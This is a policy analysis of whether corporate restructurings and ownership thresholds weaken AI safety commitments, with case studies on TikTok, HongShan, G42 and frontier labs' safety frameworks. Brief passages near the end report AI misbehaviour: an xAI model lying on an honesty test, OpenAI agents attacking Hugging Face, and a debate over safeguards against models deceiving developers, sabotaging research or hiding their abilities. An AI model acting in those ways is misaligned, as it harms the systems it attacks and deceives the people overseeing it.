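The act requires the attorney general to investigate potential violations, but in letters released in July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi had already assured technology companies that they could keep working with TikTok. The Justice Department told Apple that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" claims the United States might have had against it. The government had not enforced the law, even though it carried an $850 billion penalty. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) called the reasoning behind the letters a radical theory of presidential power.

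In his order, Trump also directs the attorney general to defend the federal government's exclusive authority to enforce the act if states or private parties try to enforce it themselves. The attorney general, TikTok's main enforcer, answers to the president who approved the deal, whereas OpenAI's safety terms have enforcers in two states who don't answer to each other. Other regulators could still act under different laws. For example, the FTC could act if the venture misled users about where it stored their data.

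Tan and Reid sued the government in March 2026, and the former employee joined them in April. They want the court to declare that the deal was not a qualified divestiture and to order the attorney general to investigate. In its motion to dismiss, the government argues that they sued too late, because the act allows only 90 days to challenge a decision and Trump made his on 25 September. By that count, the deadline was 24 December, about a month before the deal closed and the public could see its final form. The petitioners count from 22 January, which would mean they sued on the 42nd day.

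The government also argues that the petitioners lack standing, meaning they haven't suffered the kind of harm that entitles them to sue. The petitioners reply that they lost money, that one lost his job, and that ByteDance is getting users' data illegally. In July the court referred the government's motion to the judges who will hear the full case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

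### What has happened since closing

TikTok changed its privacy policy within a day of the closing to let it collect users' precise locations. Tan, Reid and Doe allege in their filing that the venture and ByteDance approved the location feature together, and that TikTok had dropped an earlier version after ByteDance employees used it to track journalists. The storage obligation limits where such data can go but not how much the venture collects, so a breach could now do more harm.

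The federal government has since allowed TikTok back on its devices. A 2022 law had banned the app and any successor developed or provided by ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". The Office of Legal Counsel interpreted "owned" to mean a controlling stake, which ByteDance no longer has. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the ban on 10 August. Masnick, Bode and colleagues object in *tiktok ban*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, that ByteDance still has a significant stake and that users never had to switch to a new app. A lawyer for the privacy group EPIC saw "very little benefit for very high risk" (EPIC, *FedScoop*, 2026).

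The opinion is the most detailed official account of how the venture operates, but it relies on the letter from the venture's general counsel. It describes the outside audits but cites no results from them. The letter was written six weeks after the closing, which may have been too early for a full audit, but the opinion came out in July. By then the attorney general, who heads the department that issued the opinion, had been entitled to Oracle's findings for almost six months. The government may have seen audits that it chose not to mention, but the public has only the company's description of its safeguards and no independent evidence that they work.

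Congress has also tried to examine the venture. Rozen (2026), in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, reported in July that Farrell would testify on 15 September. The News International's *TikTok chief security officer to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny* (2026) called the hearing the first major congressional inquiry since the restructuring and said Moolenaar's committee would hold it. The same committee has accused TikTok of backing out of a public roundtable.

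A 2019 consent decree, or court-approved settlement, on children's privacy was still in force seven months after the joint venture began. The company behind Musical.ly had accepted it the year after ByteDance merged that app into TikTok. In August 2026, ByteDance and TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle a later children's privacy case. According to Yicai Global's *TikTok Settles Children's Privacy Case With US for USD400 Million* (2026), $100 million of that is due only when a court cancels the Musical.ly decree, so the decree had not yet been cancelled.

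### Generative AI and ByteDance's own models

The requirement to retrain and monitor models covers "recommendation models" that use American users' data. It probably doesn't apply to chatbots or video generators, which aren't normally recommendation models. The other safeguards apply to whole apps, including TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the social app Lemon8. If CapCut offers an AI video generator, the venture would presumably have to review its code and protect the data users enter. The venture's content rules would apply to AI-generated videos posted on TikTok. But neither the order nor the closing announcement requires anyone to test the underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

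ByteDance keeps its flagship AI model, Doubao, and has been building AI into CapCut. The published terms don't settle whether an American CapCut user's request may go to a model on ByteDance's servers. If it may, data would leave Oracle's cloud; otherwise, ByteDance would have to put a copy of the model there or the venture would have to find another supplier. Tan, Reid and Doe report that the app stores still list a ByteDance company as CapCut's publisher, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who controls the app's AI features.

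The 2024 act could restrict ByteDance's own AI products based only on who operates them, regardless of how safe the models are. The distribution ban would apply to a Doubao app that ByteDance launched in the United States, but model weights that ByteDance posted online for anyone to download probably aren't an "application" under the act. ByteDance also hasn't signed the Seoul commitments, so an American company that built a product on those weights would inherit no safety commitment from that pledge or from the TikTok deal.

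## HongShan's separation and the rules that look at ownership

ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake in the TikTok venture is just below the level that Congress treated as foreign control. Several other American rules, and one AI developer's terms of service, also depend on who owns a company, so a separation can change whether they apply. Sequoia Capital's split from its Chinese arm, HongShan, is one such separation. HongShan invests in AI companies and doesn't train frontier models, so its case concerns investment screening rather than model testing.

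### How Sequoia divided

In June 2023 Sequoia's managing partners told investors that the firm would split into three independent businesses by 31 March 2024. Sequoia Capital would keep the United States and Europe, HongShan would take China, and Peak XV Partners would take India and Southeast Asia. The partners wrote that shared back-office functions had become "more of a hindrance than an advantage", according to the South China Morning Post's *Sequoia Capital splits into 3 firms, separating China operations from the US*. They also said that the shared brand confused the market and that companies backed by different arms competed with each other.

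These are commercial reasons, but the timing suggested a political one too, because the Biden administration was about to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. An analyst quoted by Fortune thought the break-up would have happened eventually and that tension with China had sped it up. Sequoia told the magazine that local investors already made the decisions in China and India.

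Each of Sequoia's arms had its own investment committee, but a compliance office in Menlo Park, California, checked every deal against American law, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023). Sequoia's finance chief and lawyers kept some authority over the foreign arms. About 20 per cent of the carry, the share of profit that a fund's managers keep, went to the centre of the group. If a deal made a profit of $100 million and the managers' share was the usual fifth, the centre would have received about $4 million. The arms also tried to avoid backing competing companies.

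The split was to end all of this. Fortune's source expected profit sharing and the shared back office to stop by the end of 2023, while the committee gave the date as March 2024. Most of the money could stay in the Chinese arm's funds. Americans had once made up 60 to 70 per cent of the investors in those funds, and still made up about half in 2023.

### What the committee asked, and what it didn't

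The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Sequoia in October 2023. They asked for the name of every Chinese AI, chip and quantum company that either firm had backed since 2010, along with the amounts invested, the firms' influence over each company and any state investors. They also asked who the American investors were. According to finews.asia, Sequoia said it was reviewing the letter and would respond.

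The legislators' prediction that HongShan would drop Sequoia's security screening matters most in the letter for the lapse view, but the screening was already narrow. It covered new investments in Chinese quantum computing, semiconductor and aerospace companies. It didn't cover AI, and it didn't appear to require Sequoia China to change its dealings with companies it had already backed. The legislators' examples of harmful AI investments included 4Paradigm, which had a contract to develop battlefield software for the Chinese army, and DeepGlint, a facial recognition company on an American blacklist. The screening as they described it would not have stopped either investment, whether or not HongShan kept it.

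They never directly asked whether HongShan would keep the screening. Their closest question was how Sequoia would respond if the government sanctioned a company that either firm had backed. Describing a safeguard at Sequoia could have answered that without revealing anything about HongShan's plans.

The screening was an internal rule on where to invest, and the letter doesn't mention any requirement that a company test its models or publish a safety framework. On that evidence, there was no AI safety commitment to carry over when the firms split. Investment contracts are usually private, so either firm could have agreed safety terms with a particular start-up without outsiders knowing.

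A private term of that kind would probably have survived better than the screening. Venture capital firms invest through funds that are separate legal entities, and a fund that signed a contract with a start-up would still be a party to it after its managers changed their brand. The Menlo Park office's reviews were a service from one part of the group to another, so after the group divided, the reviews would have continued only if the two firms had signed an agreement to keep them.

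### HongShan's AI investments

Since the separation was announced, press reports have named HongShan as an investor in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and in MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the Seoul signatories without a safety framework. A large shareholder could press a company to publish one, but the reports don't show what HongShan has asked for in private. MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so HongShan may since have sold some of its shares in them.

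HongShan has also invested in Manus, but the size of its stake isn't public. Most of the rules below depend more on the exact percentage an investor holds than on whether it has invested.

### The American rules on outbound investment

When Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote, the US Treasury had published only an outline of its investment restrictions, which would not have covered many investments in foreign funds. The final regulations, which took effect on 2 January 2025, partly adopted the legislators' proposal to cover Americans who invest in foreign funds.

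The regulations prohibit Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold the European Union uses for systemic risk. Above 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. The rules cover some models, such as those for military use, at lower thresholds or regardless of the number of operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Based on that model alone, an American could have bought a stake in Moonshot but would have had to notify the Treasury.

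An American firm must also take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making a prohibited investment. It controls a company if it holds more than half the votes or more than half the voting power on the board. It also controls a fund if it is the fund's general partner (the partner that manages it) or investment adviser. Receiving a fifth of the carry or running a compliance office doesn't count as control under these tests. The legislators assumed that the restrictions would have covered Sequoia's Chinese arm because the two were affiliated. Under the final wording, that would have depended on which company was legally the manager or adviser of each Chinese fund.

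After a real separation, Sequoia has no such duty for HongShan. The rules still apply personally to American citizens and permanent residents who work at HongShan, so they can't use a senior position there to direct a prohibited investment. They can comply by staying out of the decision, and HongShan's other partners can then make the investment.

American investors in HongShan's funds are the remaining link. The regulations cover an American who buys into a foreign fund knowing that it will probably invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum computing, if the fund then makes a deal that would be prohibited or notifiable for an American. Under the two main exceptions, a passive investor can commit up to $2 million, or any amount if the fund promises by contract not to use that investor's money for such deals.

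Such a contract, which the American investors could enforce, could restore some of the restraint that the split removed. But it would restrict only the use of their money, so HongShan could still invest in the same companies. Suppose a $1 billion fund with half its money from Americans wants to invest $50 million in a restricted company. The Americans would supply $25 million of that without the contract, but under it the other investors could supply the whole $50 million, which is 10 per cent of their commitment instead of 5 per cent. The company would receive the same amount either way.

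The regulations exempt payments under binding commitments that investors made before 2 January 2025. Sequoia China had raised about $9 billion in 2022, according to press reports, and Americans who committed to those funds could keep paying in.

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The act covers more countries and technologies than before, and gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. Those regulations could narrow or widen the exception for passive investors, and either change would affect HongShan's fundraising more than Sequoia's.

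Manus tested a different part of these rules, the definition of a Chinese company. In May 2025 Semafor reported that the Treasury had asked the American investor Benchmark about its investment in Manus. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly approved the deal because Manus built on other companies' models and had a parent registered in the Cayman Islands. The second reason is weaker than the first, because a company registered elsewhere still counts as Chinese if Chinese people or companies hold at least half of its shares or votes, or if its Chinese operations account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

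### The 50 per cent export rule

American export controls apply to chips, software and technical information. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive them. Historically, a subsidiary of a listed company wasn't covered unless the department listed it too, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it.

In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. A joint venture would therefore fall under the rule if two listed companies each owned 25 per cent of it, even if neither could control it alone.

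The bureau suspended the rule that November for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no policy reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. Baker McKenzie says the suspension isn't limited to Chinese companies. Unless the bureau extends the suspension again, the rule will take effect again within weeks.

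Until then, the restrictions apply only to listed companies and addresses, according to the law firm Fenwick. Selling to an unlisted subsidiary can still be risky. Kharon, which sells data on corporate ownership, points out that the bureau still takes action against front companies and shell structures. An exporter that knows a subsidiary will pass chips to its blacklisted parent can't rely on the suspension.

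Even when the rule was in force, a spin-off would have changed the result. If a listed company gave all its shares in an AI laboratory to its own shareholders, its stake would fall to zero. The laboratory could then buy American technology unless the department listed it by name, although its staff, models and ultimate investors would not have changed. The department can list the laboratory quickly, but only after officials notice the separation and decide the laboratory is a risk.

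A small change in an indirect stake can decide whether the bureau's rule covers a company. The bureau modelled the rule on American financial sanctions, which treat a company at least half owned by a listed one as listed itself. Suppose a listed company owns 51 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a laboratory. The listed company's effective share of the laboratory is only 30.6 per cent, but the laboratory is covered because the holding company is treated as listed and its whole 60 per cent counts. If the listed company sells 2 per cent of the holding company, its effective share of the laboratory drops only to 29.4 per cent, but the laboratory is no longer covered.

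### Renting chips instead of buying them

In November 2026 the same bureau adopted another rule based on ownership, and this one is in force. A Chinese company that can't import advanced chips can often rent them from a data centre in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

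"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the bureau's scale of chip performance. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The bureau counts linked data centres together. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

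The rule can also penalise a separation that has nothing to do with China. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempts qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. If an American AI company spun off its Singapore subsidiary under a local parent, the new company could lose that exemption for its next order, even if its staff and safeguards stayed the same.

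The new rule's most relevant change for AI safety may be that it formally deleted an export category for the weights of certain advanced models. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration never enforced it. After the deletion, an American developer wouldn't need a licence under that category to sell its weights to a foreign buyer, though other export restrictions could still apply.

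### Anthropic's ban and what other developers allow

These rules generally don't stop a Chinese-owned company abroad from paying to use an American model over the internet. Anthropic's ban of September 2025 stops such companies from using Anthropic's own models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales in this way.

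Anthropic worried that Chinese law could compel such customers to share data. It also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The ban is contractual, because customers agree to follow the policy on supported regions when they accept Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic doesn't need to go to court to cut off a customer that breaks the policy. Anthropic adopted the ban itself, and a new owner could drop it just as easily.

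OpenAI and Google allowed sales that Anthropic had banned. In July 2026 both confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), which retells a Financial Times investigation. The Pentagon has accused all three parent companies of links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal, and Constantin treats that as the problem in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026).

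Even if the export rule had not been suspended, it wouldn't necessarily have stopped them. The Pentagon's list of alleged military companies is separate from the Entity List, and being on it doesn't by itself bring a company's subsidiaries under export controls.

OpenAI blocks access from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". In June it had suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, and The News International gives possible distillation as the reason. Monitoring had caught the suspected misuse, which supports OpenAI's approach. But if the suspicion was right, some copying had already happened, which Anthropic's ban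 is meant to prevent.

A separation matters more under Anthropic's approach than under OpenAI's. If Alibaba sold its Singapore subsidiary to local investors, Anthropic could accept the subsidiary as a customer the next day. OpenAI's decision would depend more on the subsidiary's location and past behavior, which the sale would not change.

### From 51 to 49 per cent

Suppose Fir, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owns 51 per cent of Elm, an AI developer in Singapore that has trained a model using 2 × 10^25 operations. Fir sells 2 per cent of Elm to a Singaporean fund and keeps 49 per cent. No other owner is Chinese or on the list. The table treats the export rule as if its suspension had ended.

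| Rule | Fir owns 51 per cent | Fir owns 49 per cent | What could still matter at 49 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment rules | Americans can't invest in Elm | Elm isn't Chinese on the basis of shares | Fir has half the votes, or most of Elm's revenue or spending is in China |
| 50 per cent export rule | Elm needs a licence wherever Fir would | Elm isn't covered | Another listed company buys 1 per cent; shared directors are a warning sign for exporters |
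| Rule on renting chips | Elm is covered if Fir is its ultimate parent | Unclear | Whether Fir still counts as the ultimate parent |
| Anthropic's ban | Elm can't use Claude | Elm isn't automatically banned | Fir controls Elm in some other way |
| OpenAI's approach | Elm may have access in Singapore | No change | Signs of misuse, such as distillation |

Two of these rules would apply differently to a 50-50 joint venture. The export rule applies from 50 per cent ownership, while the ownership threshold in Anthropic's policy is more than 50 per cent. Anthropic could still refuse the venture, because its ban also covers control without a majority.

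Fir could easily keep control of Elm with 49 per cent of the shares. If hundreds of small investors hold the rest and few of them vote, Fir would win most votes. A shareholders' agreement could let it appoint the chief executive or veto the budget. Fir could also own the model, license it to Elm as ByteDance does with TikTok's algorithm, and threaten to end the licence. Or the Singaporean fund might have agreed to vote as Fir instructs, so the sale would have changed little beyond who owns the shares.

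An outsider can usually find a Singaporean company's shareholders in the public register, but not the agreements between them. Anthropic would have to ask Elm for those documents, and Elm might refuse or leave some out. This difficulty is the main practical argument for a fixed percentage. A customer, supplier or bank can check it without judging how much influence is too much, and two of them using the same register should reach the same answer. The drawback is that everyone can also see exactly how much Fir has to sell to get below the percentage.

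Developers and governments can reduce that problem by treating an ownership percentage as a presumption instead of a final answer. For example, Anthropic could require any company with a Chinese stake between 25 and 50 per cent to show that the Chinese owner doesn't appoint its managers or supply its technology. A sale of 2 per cent would then no longer decide whether the company has access. But some harmless companies would lose access because they couldn't produce the evidence in time, and others would have to give confidential contracts to a supplier.

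Whether to add small stakes together is a separate difficulty for companies backed by venture capital. HongShan rarely needs a majority, and a start-up may have five Chinese investors with 12 per cent each, or 60 per cent in total. The export rule adds up only the stakes of listed companies, so it wouldn't apply to ordinary Chinese investors, who aren't listed. The outbound investment rules would add up all five stakes. Anthropic's policy refers to ownership by "companies headquartered in unsupported regions", which suggests it adds them up too, though it includes no guidance on how to treat investors who have never acted together.

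### Microsoft's agreement with G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, would have passed any test based on Chinese ownership. But American officials were worried about its Chinese suppliers and investments, including Huawei equipment in its data centres and a stake in ByteDance. G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, and it reportedly agreed to remove the Huawei equipment.

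In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also made a binding agreement on security and responsible use, in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They did not publish its text when they announced it.

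Smith described some of the terms to Reuters the following month. Microsoft could seek large financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts. G42 would have to check who its customers were. The companies were still discussing how to protect model weights if Microsoft ever sent them to the Emirates. Access to the most sensitive technology would come in a later phase and would need American export licences.

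This approach handles the 49 per cent problem better than an ownership rule. If G42's shareholders sold 2 per cent of the company, G42's duties to Microsoft would stay the same. If G42 bought Chinese equipment again, Microsoft could act even though no shares had changed hands. Microsoft can also cut off services that run on its own cloud, which is faster than arbitration.

G42 could still weaken the agreement by moving its data centres into a new company and selling most of the shares. Under the default rules for contracts, the new company would owe Microsoft nothing unless it had signed the agreement or G42 had promised to make any buyer sign. The agreement's text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains such a promise. The new company would still need Microsoft's cloud services, at least for a while, so Microsoft could refuse to keep providing them unless the company signed.

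Enforcement also depends on Microsoft, which would lose a large customer and damage its own investment if it cut G42 off, so it might tolerate small breaches. The American government is a useful second enforcer because it can refuse licences for the next shipment of chips. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Emirates, so officials will have regular opportunities to ask whether G42 has kept its promises.

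Unlike HongShan, G42 has also signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. Microsoft could also make its services depend on G42 following that framework, by treating a serious breach of it as a breach of contract. Microsoft would then have both the right and the technical means to enforce G42's promise about severe risks, for as long as G42 needed Microsoft's cloud.

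## Whether commitments lapse as often without a restructuring

Most AI companies don't depend on a partner the way G42 depends on Microsoft, so they can weaken a safety framework whether or not they restructure. Critics accuse OpenAI and xAI of breaking their own frameworks since they reorganised, but that counts against restructuring only if companies that kept the same form have kept their frameworks more reliably. Several groups have scored companies against their promises, though none set out to compare companies that restructured with those that didn't.

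### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies began making to the Biden administration in July 2023, using evidence up to the end of 2024. The paper divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

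The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI, which had not yet restructured, scored highest at 83 per cent, and Apple scored lowest at 13 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by then, scored 37 per cent, while the other six companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 74 per cent. The deal may not explain this gap, because Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, which signed two months later, also scored 37 per cent without losing their teams to a larger company. Inflection also earned a point that OpenAI missed, for empowering its trust and safety team. Some of Inflection's points may rest on documents from before the deal, because the researchers accepted evidence from 2023 onwards.

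The study measures what companies disclose, so a zero can mean that a company broke its promise or kept it but published nothing about it. It also gives each company a single score, which can't show whether Inflection did worse after the deal than before.

### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. Neither had restructured, so restructuring can't explain the gap between them. The assessors also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They warned that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or diluting it.

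The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year, so grades can be compared over time. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Eight of the nine had an overall grade from the previous winter. The grades for OpenAI and xAI fell. Among the other six companies, the grades for DeepSeek and Z.ai fell, Meta's rose, and those for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same.

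Both restructured companies, OpenAI and xAI, therefore received lower grades, compared with two of the other six. But if the four falling grades were distributed at random among the eight companies, both would be among the four about 21 per cent of the time. The result also depends on whether Z.ai's stock market listing in January 2026 counts as a restructuring. If it does, the grades of all three restructured companies fell, compared with one of the other five, which would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The overall grade also covers much more than whether a company kept its commitments. For example, the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents in this edition, and either could lower a company's grade even if its framework had not changed.

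Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers of open models. A strict panel would probably lower every company's grade, but this would affect a comparison between two groups of companies less than the grades themselves.

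The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Of the four, only OpenAI had restructured. This finding is more useful here than the grades because it concerns one kind of promise, which three companies weakened or dropped without restructuring.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented. Its earlier policy implied that it would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic gave three reasons:

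- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but that didn't prove they were dangerous.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not imposing similar requirements on its rivals.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible".

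Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said the old policy had put Anthropic under heavy pressure to conclude that its models fell short of the thresholds. If a company has to stop when it finds danger while its competitors continue, it has a reason to avoid finding danger. Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections but weakened its promises about future ones. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop a government from stealing model weights, but it doesn't promise to do so alone. The old promise was also weaker than many people assumed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. In return, the new version commits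 Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a pause commitment that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to promise less and offer nothing in return.

None of Anthropic's stated reasons for the change concerns its owners. Competition is enough to explain the change, though a supporter of the lapse view might suspect that Anthropic was already preparing for its November listing.

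On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, Google replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said it had also run further tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, so the group suspected that Deep Think had been running on the newer model.

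Anthropic, which had not restructured, also wrote its separate document for SB 53, months before OpenAI (2026) did. This supports the earlier conclusion that OpenAI's document is narrower because of the law, not the restructuring.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about three months after its restructuring. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged research or hid its abilities. The group accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

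OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, described the framework's wording as "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

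OpenAI's own system card weakens its defence. OpenAI admits in it that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It also reports that government testers at CAISI saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this fell short of what a full safeguards report would need. On OpenAI's reading, a required protection depended on an ability that it couldn't measure well.

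California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that those models plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The models in the attack were different from those at issue in February, so the attack doesn't show whether OpenAI was right then.

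OpenAI's restructuring is a poor explanation for this dispute. The disputed wording dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and Google was defending a similar decision within days. In both cases the company argued about its framework after releasing a model.

OpenAI's slowdown over Astra is also the clearest example of a company making a sacrifice for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of models the company planned to release. The company also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company attributed its new measures to its models' growing abilities as well as to the attack. By late September it was still writing a framework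 to codify the new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A study that counted only broken promises would miss this slowdown by a restructured company, which came six months after Anthropic, with its structure unchanged, dropped its promise to pause.

### Telling a lapse from an update

A fair comparison needs a rule for which changes count as lapses. The Seoul commitments provide a basis for one, since they let signatories change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. The table uses a stricter version, under which a change counts as a lapse unless the company published it before the release or decision it affected.

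| Date | Company | What happened | Published beforehand? | Restructured by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion from its framework's risk categories | Yes | No, but it was planning to |
| August 2025 | xAI | Released a coding model that lied in 71.9 per cent of cases on an honesty test; its framework's limit was 50 per cent | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Reinterpreted when its misalignment safeguards apply | No, on release | Yes |
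| February 2026 | Google | Updated Deep Think without publishing new evaluations | No | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its implied promise to pause | Yes | No |

On this test, the two restructured companies account for two of the three apparent lapses. xAI said its limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, and OpenAI said it was only clarifying its original meaning. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion risks to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. This was six months before its restructuring closed but four months after proposing one, so whether the change counts as before or after the restructuring depends on which date a researcher chooses.

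The test is also too lenient on a company that openly abandons all its commitments. Someone outside the company would have to judge whether the new rule protects the public as well as the old one. Even a public announcement of changes can be incomplete. Anthropic's, for example, did not mention that the company had removed a commitment to delete weights.

Some events are hard to classify even with a good rule. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, but in both accounts separate leaders handle biological and cyber risks. Researchers might disagree about whether to record this as a lost safeguard or a change of management.

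### Comparing the Seoul signatories

The Seoul pledge comes closest to a fair test, because twenty companies promised to publish a framework, most by the same deadline. At least four have restructured: OpenAI, xAI, Inflection and 01.AI. The table uses METR's record of what each company published.

| | Restructured | Not restructured |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 2 (OpenAI, xAI) | 10 |
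| Published something narrower | 0 | 2 (IBM, Samsung Electronics) |
| Published no framework | 2 (Inflection, 01.AI) | 4 (MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu) |
| Share with a framework | 50 per cent | 63 per cent |

The gap is small in practice. If one more restructured company had published a framework, that group's share would be 75 per cent, the higher of the two. If four signatories were drawn at random, two or fewer would have a framework about 53 per cent of the time.

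A more serious problem is that apparently none of the four companies restructured between signing and the February 2025 deadline, so the table can't show that a restructuring caused any of them to miss it. Inflection made its deal with Microsoft before it signed. xAI combined with X a month after the deadline, and OpenAI restructured eight months after it. 01.AI signed only three days before the Paris summit and reorganised its holding company later.

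Widening the definition to include stock market listings would add Zhipu, MiniMax and Anthropic to the restructured group, but it would not solve this problem. The group's share would fall to three out of seven, or 43 per cent, against 69 per cent for the rest. But Zhipu and MiniMax had missed the deadline almost a year before they listed.

The two groups also differ in ways that affect their commitments. Most of the companies that haven't restructured are large, established businesses such as Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung, with lawyers and compliance staff who can write a framework. The four restructured companies are start-ups that needed money or a new strategy. A company that has largely stopped competing at the frontier, like Inflection or 01.AI, is more likely both to restructure and to neglect a safety framework. Journalists and watchdogs also examine OpenAI far more closely than Naver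 or G42, so they will find more lapses at OpenAI even if all three companies have the same number.

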